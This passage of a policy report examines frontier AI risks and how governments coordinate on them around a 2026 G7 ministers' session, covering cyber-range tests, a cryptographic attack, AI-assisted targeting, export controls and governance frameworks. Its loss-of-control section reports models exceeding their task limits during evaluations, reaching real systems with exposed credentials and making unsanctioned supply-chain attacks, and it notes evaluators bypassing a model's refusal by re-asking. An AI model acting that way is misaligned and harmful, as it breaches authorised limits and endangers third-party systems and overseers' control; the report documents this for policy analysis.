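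OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a range, which the institute took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, succeeding in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

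The institute also estimates how long a task the best models can complete four times out of five, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and that spring's models then exceeded that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

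Before the ministers met, the AI evaluation firm Irregular had also tested a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the tasks Irregular grades as hard, up from 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top grade. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model can meet that threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

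Stronger evidence for that rating came after the session. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest cyber range, a network it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The network followed many standard defensive practices, and the institute had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, while the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, starting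 the day after the AI session, so that result cannot have been part of the discussion.

The conditions mostly favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the conditions in detail. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, roughly what an intruder with a foothold would have, though they still had no passwords. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies', which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

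The test's lack of safeguards limits the result less for a foreign ministry than for an ordinary OpenAI customer, because a state that trains its own model or steals one can leave the safeguards off. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation, because governments watch their most valuable networks closely and the test didn't show whether the models could avoid detection.

By 9 November, many more flaws were known, but real-world attacks had not risen to match. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, spoke of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,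 warns cyber chief*. Horne expected attackers to exploit old, tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale rather than use new methods. Defenders were finding the same weaknesses, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

On 24 November, two weeks after the session, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The rise began before the ministers met. The rise does not contradict Horne, because attackers can use AI more often without the total number of successful attacks growing. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked, which is far short of the original research the institute saw in its tests.

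### Cryptography

Frontier models can also find flaws in the mathematics that keeps communications secret and authentic. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reports that the model Mythos Preview and an Anthropic researcher found a much faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Computers use such schemes to check that a message or website is genuine. An international team, including researchers at Leiden University, designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers, which could break most schemes now in use. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard.

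HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers already knew that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, and Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the original security but remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. The research took about 60 hours and $100,000 in model use, and the researcher was not a specialist in lattices. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

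Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack does not affect the other candidates. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, pointed out that the model had combined well-known tools and invented no fundamentally new mathematics. The blogger found this especially concerning because AI is well suited to searching thoroughly through known methods. Mythos Preview also sped up an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but only on a version with 7 of its 10 rounds, and the attack remains far from practical.

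Anthropic reported the flaw in HAWK to its designers in June and to the public in July. The security problem is that an intelligence agency that found a similar flaw in a scheme already in use would have good reason to keep it secret and exploit it.

### Targeting in the war on Iran

The United States was already using AI to choose targets on a large scale by the time of the Paris meeting. In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir. Maven combines intelligence from many sources, identifies priority targets and helps officers choose weapons, as Klare (2026) described in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Officers can plan strikes in minutes, when planning once took hours or days, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school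 strike*.

Maven takes some of its data from language models such as Anthropic's Claude, but it is not itself a frontier model. It is also not an autonomous weapon, and so falls outside the subject on which governments agreed at the UN on 21 November to start developing rules. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), an article that appeared after the session, reports that Maven helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month.

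On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare puts it at more than 170. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

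Old information was part of the cause, according to all the reports. In March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible. Officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor, but reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

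Sources disagree about how much of the error to attribute to AI. Semafor's sources blamed people. Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. However, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* on the French site Developpez.com, Bloomberg reported in September that the Pentagon's investigators had named excessive reliance on Maven as a contributing cause, along with faulty intelligence and outdated images. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

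These accounts can all be partly true. If a person approves a target that software recommended on the basis of an old record, the data, the software and the person have all contributed. It remains unclear whether officers working at Maven's pace had time to check. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time for such reviews was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

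The case was relevant to the other governments in Paris because an ally that fights alongside the United States and shares intelligence with a system like Maven may be partly responsible for a strike without being able to inspect how the system ranked the target. No published account shows that anyone raised Maven or Minab in the AI session.

### Biological weapons

AI companies' warnings about biological risk are stronger than the experimental evidence. Developers promise stricter safeguards for models that reach set thresholds of dangerous capability. Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that could help someone make known types of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new types. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In November it judged that a newer model, Claude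 Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such capability tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the danger more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. Laboratory work depends on practical skill, which a written answer may not supply, so a model can do well on biology questions without making a beginner much more capable in the laboratory.

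The trial does not show that Anthropic set its lower threshold in the wrong place. The models dated from mid-2025, more than a year before the Paris meeting, and a result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a modest effect. The trial also involved only novices, so it could not measure how much a model might help the staff of a state weapons laboratory, who already have the practical skills, with design and troubleshooting. On the evidence public by 9 November, the ministers' warning about biological weapons was a reasonable precaution, but it had much less experimental support than their warning about cyberattacks.

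### Loss of control

Evaluators look for behaviour that could lead to loss of control, such as a model going beyond the limits of its task or hiding what it has done, because nobody can measure loss of control itself in advance. They give the model a task in a test environment and record any unauthorised action.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The AI Security Institute found unsanctioned behaviour in one of its own exercises, which compared two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers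 with software or services that other people rely on.

In these cases the people in charge found out what the models had done, and on 1 October the institute announced tighter security for its evaluations. The episodes are evidence that containment can fail, but much weaker evidence that a model would resist its operators.

Governments have reason to care about frontier AI even if no company on their territory builds it. A model that escapes a test in one country may enter a network in another, where the victim sees only an intrusion. The victim's government then has to decide whether another state, a criminal or an accident was responsible, while the developer abroad holds most of the relevant records. During a crisis, it might guess wrong. Governments have long used hotlines and military notifications to prevent such mistakes, and foreign ministries have experience with these arrangements.

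### Who has the most capable models

Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, developed Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and both Astra models. Google, the other leading developer, is also American. Most of the other states at the Paris session therefore depend on models they did not build and whose release they do not control.

That dependence has already had practical effects. When Anthropic published the HAWK result in July, it had not released Mythos Preview to the public. It gave advance copies of its cryptography findings to the American government and to companies, and named no other government in its announcement. The United States can also restrict access by law. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, according to the legal publication Lawfare. In November, after the session, OpenAI gave only approved security users access to a version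 of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions on hacking, so a company in San Francisco decides which defenders in countries such as South Korea and Egypt can use it.

Britain has partly worked around this by having its institute test some American models before their release. That way the government learns early what the models can do, though it still can't decide who gets them.

The main alternative comes from China, whose developers publish the weights of many strong models. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run them, and neither Washington nor the developer can take them back. The AI Security Institute found that in 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber tests. It later found that the gap had narrowed, and The Decoder reported that the best open models matched the frontier of four months earlier. The institute's comparison covered progress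 only up to February, and the institute did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Open models give dependent states more choice, but attackers can use them too. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to help with reverse engineering (working out how a program functions in order to find its flaws), but the evaluators got past the refusal by asking again. The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it cannot do this effectively once someone else is running the model. The institute regards the months before open models catch up as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Governments without that access can do less to prepare in that time.

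### Whether frontier AI shifts power between states

The argument that frontier AI shifts power rests mainly on cost and timing. Skilled hackers are scarce and take states years to train. If a model can break into a hardened network for a few hundred dollars, a government with enough computing power can attempt thousands of intrusions at once, using money and chips in place of some of those hackers. A state that gets such a model first can also search other countries' systems for flaws months before those countries can use one to search their own. Rivals have noticed, and China's top intelligence official has warned about American models.

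If a country's hospitals, banks and ministries depend on a foreign AI model to defend themselves, the supplier's government gains leverage over that country, even if it never uses that leverage. This dependence resembles older kinds, such as reliance on American satellite navigation, but a company can change or withdraw an AI model in a day.

There are good reasons to doubt that the shift will be large. A lead of a few months matters only if a government can turn it into results, and the United States did not get a decisive outcome in the war on Iran, even though Iran had no comparable system. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted", yet Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers in late November. Feldstein argued that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory.

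Cyber tests of the models have so far not included human defenders, and real attackers were still exploiting old weaknesses in November. Defenders can also use the models. Software makers issued patches at record rates after the Five Eyes warning, and those patches protect every country that installs them, regardless of who owns the model that found the flaw. But Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that attackers would gain more for now because defenders could not yet use AI as freely.

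The case that frontier AI shifts power between countries is strongest for cyber operations over months, against countries that are slow to patch. It is weaker for war, where the best-documented example produced many strikes but did not lead to a settlement, and weaker still for biology. The NCSC's main advice is still to update promptly, control access tightly and keep good records of network activity. A government can insist on all of these without having a frontier developer of its own.

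## How states coordinate on AI risks, and the balance with innovation

When the ministers met in Paris, no treaty required developers to test a frontier model before releasing it, or to tell other governments when one caused harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models on the European market to evaluate them and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Elsewhere, governments relied mostly on voluntary reports, joint technical work and political meetings.

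The Saudi readout lists coordination and the balance with innovation as the session's second and third subjects but names no arrangement for either. Judging by press summaries, the only arrangement the G7 ministers named in their later declaration was the Hiroshima AI Process.

### What developers report about themselves

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows the Hiroshima process's voluntary code of conduct, so the G7 added a questionnaire, the reporting framework. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened it in February 2025. Developers describe, among other things, how they look for dangerous capabilities, protect their models from theft, handle incidents and label AI-generated material, and the OECD publishes their answers. The first 20 organisations to respond included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and several Japanese firms.

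A developer that ignores the questionnaire faces no penalty. Nor does the OECD audit whether a company that answers really does what it describes.

In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers commended a revised version of the framework and noted "significantly broader private sector engagement". They also welcomed developing countries that had newly joined the Friends Group, through which governments outside the G7 support the process. States like the Paris guests can join the group, but they would not report anything themselves, because companies fill in the questionnaire.

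The process only partly addresses the foreign ministers' concerns about hostile states and groups. The questionnaire can show whether a developer has safeguards against misuse, but it collects no information about attackers and has no procedure for warning a government during an attack.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the South Korean firms Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models from posing them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do this. Companies set their own risk thresholds, though, and no outside body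 was responsible for deciding when a model had crossed one.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies, compared with the 20 that had signed. Signatories that had not published a policy lost only some credibility. The EU has since brought the idea into regulation. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models are asked to produce a similar framework as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

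In Seoul, governments signed a text agreeing that "severe risks could be posed" by models able to help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's list of signatories includes all seven G7 members, the EU and three of the five guests in Paris (Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Ukraine), but not Egypt or Brazil. Those three guests had therefore accepted part of the G7's November warning more than two years earlier.

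That agreement did not carry over to the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Around 60 countries, including China, signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). Their reasons differed. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government thought the declaration included too little on national security.

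### What governments test together

The Seoul summit also produced a network of public testing bodies. Its members agreed to share information about models' capabilities and risks, and to monitor "AI harms and safety incidents", according to the UK government. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

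In the network's joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests on the same model, often in different languages, and compare their results. The comparison can reveal when a model seems safer in one country's test because of how the evaluators phrased a question or how many attempts they allowed.

The network cannot make a developer hand over a model. Each institute relies on its own agreements with companies or on models whose weights are public, and no rule requires members to share anything. Most of the five guests invited to Paris are not members, since only South Korea was among the founders.

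Germany and Italy were at first represented only through the EU. Germany has since decided to set up its own institute, but the institute's remit is unsettled. According to LawAI, the National Security Council's decision seems mainly to concern what advanced models mean for German cybersecurity, while the unit the institute will grow from is meant to cover both security and safety.

In May, the digital ministers tried to connect this technical work with the Hiroshima process. They promised to "initiate discussions" with members of the network and the OECD, so that governments and companies could compare risk assessments more easily. If French and Japanese evaluators measure hacking ability in different ways, neither government can safely rely on the other's result, and a developer may have to take both tests.

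A promise to start discussions is modest, and the United States reportedly blocked France's proposal for a joint group, which would have gone further. On the public record, G7 governments are willing to compare testing methods but have not agreed to pool what they learn about particular models. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027 and will set that year's programme.

The G7's language on misuse changed in under six months. In their May declaration, the digital ministers mentioned "malicious actors", cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. In November the foreign ministers added nuclear weapons and explosives and specified that the malicious actors could be states. The digital ministers had written of "secure" AI, used the word "safety" only for the protection of children online, and described their approach to the risks as "pro-innovation".

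### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June the G7 leaders and their guests had a working lunch with about a dozen heads of technology companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the heads of France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Donald Trump brought Marco Rubio and the secretaries of the treasury and commerce, and they discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Rubio therefore heard the leading developers discuss this subject five months before the foreign ministers' session.

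Amodei and Hassabis proposed a coalition under American leadership that would shape international rules, according to two people who spoke anonymously to the broadcaster CNBC. Altman wanted an international forum for testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada was receptive to the coalition, but that the lunch produced no binding commitments. The G7 leaders' public request to the companies was instead to give minors safe experiences suited to their age, according to La Nación's *El G7 llamó a los líderes de empresas de IA* (2026).

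Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). A month later all three men had published plans for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that they agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about Washington's role in it. Companies that ask for regulation may be sincere and also expect to benefit, because a large developer can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small one. The three companies are American or American-owned, so an American-led body would also suit them better than one in which Egypt or Brazil had an equal vote.

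### The Call for Control and the United Nations

A group of mostly smaller countries asked for more in September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September with signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, probably led the effort, since they head the list and issued a joint message on AI that day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Another country may have joined, or the count may include Finland twice, because both its president and prime minister signed.

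The leaders pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. They then made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
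3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The Call's boldest demand is for mandatory testing, but the signatories addressed it to companies, which can't impose it on their competitors. Only the governments that signed could do that, and they did not promise to. The signatories asked UN members only to "explore" the idea of the institution. The Call has no deadline, and a signatory that does nothing faces no consequence.

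Its larger weakness is its list of signatories. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on it in September, and neither the United States nor China, home to most frontier developers, had signed. None of the five Paris guests had either. Egypt's absence is a little surprising, since the signatories wanted to avoid widening the gap in access to AI, and Badr Abdelatty made a similar point in Paris. However, the list was still open, and a government may support such a text without signing it in the first days.

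The 15-member UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September. Unlike the other bodies described here, it can impose obligations on every state. In 2004, for example, it required all governments to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. In principle it could pass a similar resolution about AI models that help such groups. But China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States could each veto it, and none of the five was on the September list for the Call. The meeting is not known to have led to any binding decision on frontier models. Since the council's debates on AI began in 2023, governments have mainly used them to state their positions.

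### How slowly binding rules come

On 21 November, twelve days after the Paris session, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They had been discussing them for 13 years, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to write a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

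Even if the experts finish on time, they will deliver the text 15 years after the talks began, and a treaty would still need ratification. Frontier models change much faster. If the length of the cyber tasks they can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate the British institute estimated in February, it would grow more than thirtyfold while the experts were drafting.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, are a somewhat unfair test of diplomacy. Several armies already want these weapons, and the talks work by consensus, so one government can hold up all the others. Under the same convention, states agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before such weapons had spread. Frontier AI is probably more like autonomous weapons, because the states that would have to accept the most restrictions also have the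 most to lose.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they report, test or discuss, and with whom | If a party does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Developers, through the OECD | Answers about how they manage risk, for the public | Its name is missing from the OECD's site |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Safety frameworks, for the public | Loss of credibility |
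| Evaluation network | Public testing bodies of ten founding members | Joint tests and findings, with one another | No penalty |
| Digital ministers' declaration | G7 members and the EU | Planned talks on comparing risk assessments | No penalty |
| Évian lunch | G7 leaders, guests and company chiefs | Proposals for standards and testing, in private | No commitment to break |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Demands to companies, governments and the UN | No penalty |
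| Security Council | 15 member states | National positions on AI | No known obligation on frontier models |
| Geneva talks | Parties to a UN weapons convention | A draft text on autonomous weapons | Any one of them can block agreement |

### The American order and the withdrawn models

In June 2026 the United States set up a voluntary system for examining new models. Ten days later, acting alone, it used its export laws to cut foreigners off from two of them, which was the strictest measure against a frontier model that year.

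The executive order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mainly about defending computer networks. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". They also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a company could ask whether an unfinished model qualified. The company could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section containing these measures authorises a mandatory licence.

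The White House had already softened the plan out of concern for innovation. It postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May because officials feared the original order could harm American competitiveness, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A White House spokeswoman said the order would "balance innovation and security", IAPP reported. The Saudi readout from Paris contains a very similar phrase, which is evidently broad enough to describe very different policies.

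On 12 June, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The directive covered foreigners inside the country because American export law can treat showing them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available.

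The government apparently feared that users could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round the safeguards that stop it from helping with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details. The company said it had seen a demonstration of the method, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said testers, including the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and it conceded that no model was likely to resist every jailbreak. Without details of the concern, outsiders could not weigh the government's case against the company's.

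The Commerce Department eased its controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

OpenAI delayed its planned open launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, though it did not face a ban. It first released the model on 26 June to a few trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration gave it the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

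The administration and its critics disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which companies and organisations got early access to new models, a choice that developers had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases, according to a republished version of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The order supports the official's account, but the events of June support the critics. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight may not regard a request as voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, both call the result a licensing system in practice.

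U.S. officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. People familiar with it told The Wall Street Journal that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts open-weight models from American companies (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The exemption helps innovation, since many firms build on open models, but it is odd for security because nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

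### What the withdrawal meant for other countries

The directive made no exception for allies. It applied to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Because it covered "any foreign national", it also applied to users in all five countries that later sent guests to Paris. British users were not exempt, even though Britain's own institute had helped test Fable's safeguards.

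The immediate harm was probably limited because Fable 5 was out of service for less than three weeks, it had only just launched, and customers could go back to an older Anthropic model or use a competitor's. A hospital or ministry would have suffered more if it had spent a year building its systems around the model.

Governments worried more about the precedent. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that the European Commission said the controls should not discriminate. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". Emmanuel Macron was more measured. He thought it was good that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated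 Press report in Newsday.

At Évian, a few days after the ban, the Europeans mostly avoided criticising it and asked for better terms. They wanted Washington to treat them as "trusted partners" with access to the most advanced models, The National (2026) reported, and diplomats described the talks as "delicate and evolving". Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron also discussed possible solutions with Amodei. Officials had not defined "trusted partner". The term could mean countries or companies, according to a source cited in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

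American officials decide in either case, but whether they approve whole countries or companies matters a great deal to a country like Egypt. If they approve countries, close allies will probably come first. If they approve companies, an Egyptian bank might get access through an approved American supplier even if the Egyptian government has none.

Besides its commercial argument, France argued on security grounds that denying the models to allies was itself dangerous, because governments need strong tools to protect their energy, water, communications and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. An American export ban restricts defenders who obey the law but not attackers who use a stolen or foreign model. Tech Policy Press reported that a group of cybersecurity experts led by Alex Stamos also wrote an open letter urging the administration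 to reverse the ban.

By October the public still did not know whether the American framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists this among the questions the administration had left unclear. Unless allied governments had received private assurances, their foreign ministers arrived in Paris without knowing whether their own evaluators would see the next American model before its release.

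Countries that want to depend less on Washington have two main options, though neither fully replaces a frontier model. They can support their own developers, such as Mistral, which have less computing power than the American leaders, or they can build on open-weight models. Just Security argued that most governments will never have the resources to build frontier models from scratch, and that restricting American open models would push them towards Chinese ones. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) made a similar point about closed models, warning that the June measures could help Chinese competitors sell abroad. A control meant to protect American security might therefore weaken American influence over the AI that other countries use.

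### Whether safety rules slow adoption

Opponents of strict rules argue that every review takes time, during which companies and public services can't adopt the model. The June events are some evidence for this. GPT-5.6 reached most users later than OpenAI had planned, and OpenAI delayed another set of tools while the administration completed its framework, according to Ramkumar. TechTarget advised companies' technology chiefs to allow for the review when planning purchases.

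A 30-day delay matters in this industry because the best open models are only about four months behind, so a full review could use up a quarter of a leading developer's head start. That is close to the worst case, since the order sets 30 days as a maximum and a company can give the government access while it completes its own tests.

Different national rules would add to the cost. A Norwegian official called companies' concern about fragmented requirements "genuine" in a speech on the Hiroshima process, according to the Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*. The official concluded that countries should cooperate more, because fraud crosses borders too.

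Supporters of testing reply that it speeds adoption, because hospitals, banks and ministries will use a model sooner if a competent body has already examined it. The digital ministers took this view in May, when they called secure and trustworthy AI a foundation for faster adoption. The return of Anthropic's models gives this view some support. The Commerce Department first allowed Mythos 5 back for defenders it had approved, then lifted the remaining controls once the company had strengthened its safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

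But the government was reopening a market that it had closed itself. The sequence shows that better safeguards can end a ban, but not that customers adopt tested models faster than untested ones. Showing that would require comparing similar customers with and without access to independent test results, which the June events don't allow. They even include a counterexample, since Fable 5 was withdrawn despite thousands of hours of testing before its launch.

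The case is more relevant to the predictability of regulation than to testing. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry missed the more conventional regulation of the Biden years, although those rules were one reason many of them had welcomed Trump. Axios' *AI+ Government* likewise blamed the uncertainty on interventions in individual cases without clear rules. Companies can plan for a 30-day review with a published standard, but not for a letter that arrives in the late afternoon and takes effect immediately.

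Testing can speed adoption abroad only if a government accepts another country's results and says in advance how it will act on them. The evaluation network has begun the technical work of making tests comparable, but no G7 government has publicly promised to let a model into its market, or to keep one available to its allies, if a partner's institute passes it.

The companies' position hardened after the Paris session. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day in early December, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). These firms have the most to gain from fast adoption, so their call for limits makes it harder to argue that safety rules are simply a burden on them. Smaller developers and countries still waiting for access may see it differently, since they would be delayed without having had the head start.

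## The Paris Call on AI safety, signed the same day

The Paris Call for AI safety and security is a political declaration that heads of state or government and leaders of AI companies signed on 9 November 2026. They agreed it at a meeting President Emmanuel Macron held at the Élysée. The G7 foreign ministers met their guests the same day at the foreign ministry. France hosted both meetings, but each had its own participants and its own text. The Call commits its signatories to more than the G7 ministers promised, including means of shutting models down. Neither the United States nor any of the five states invited to the ministers' meeting signed it.

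### Macron's meeting at the Élysée

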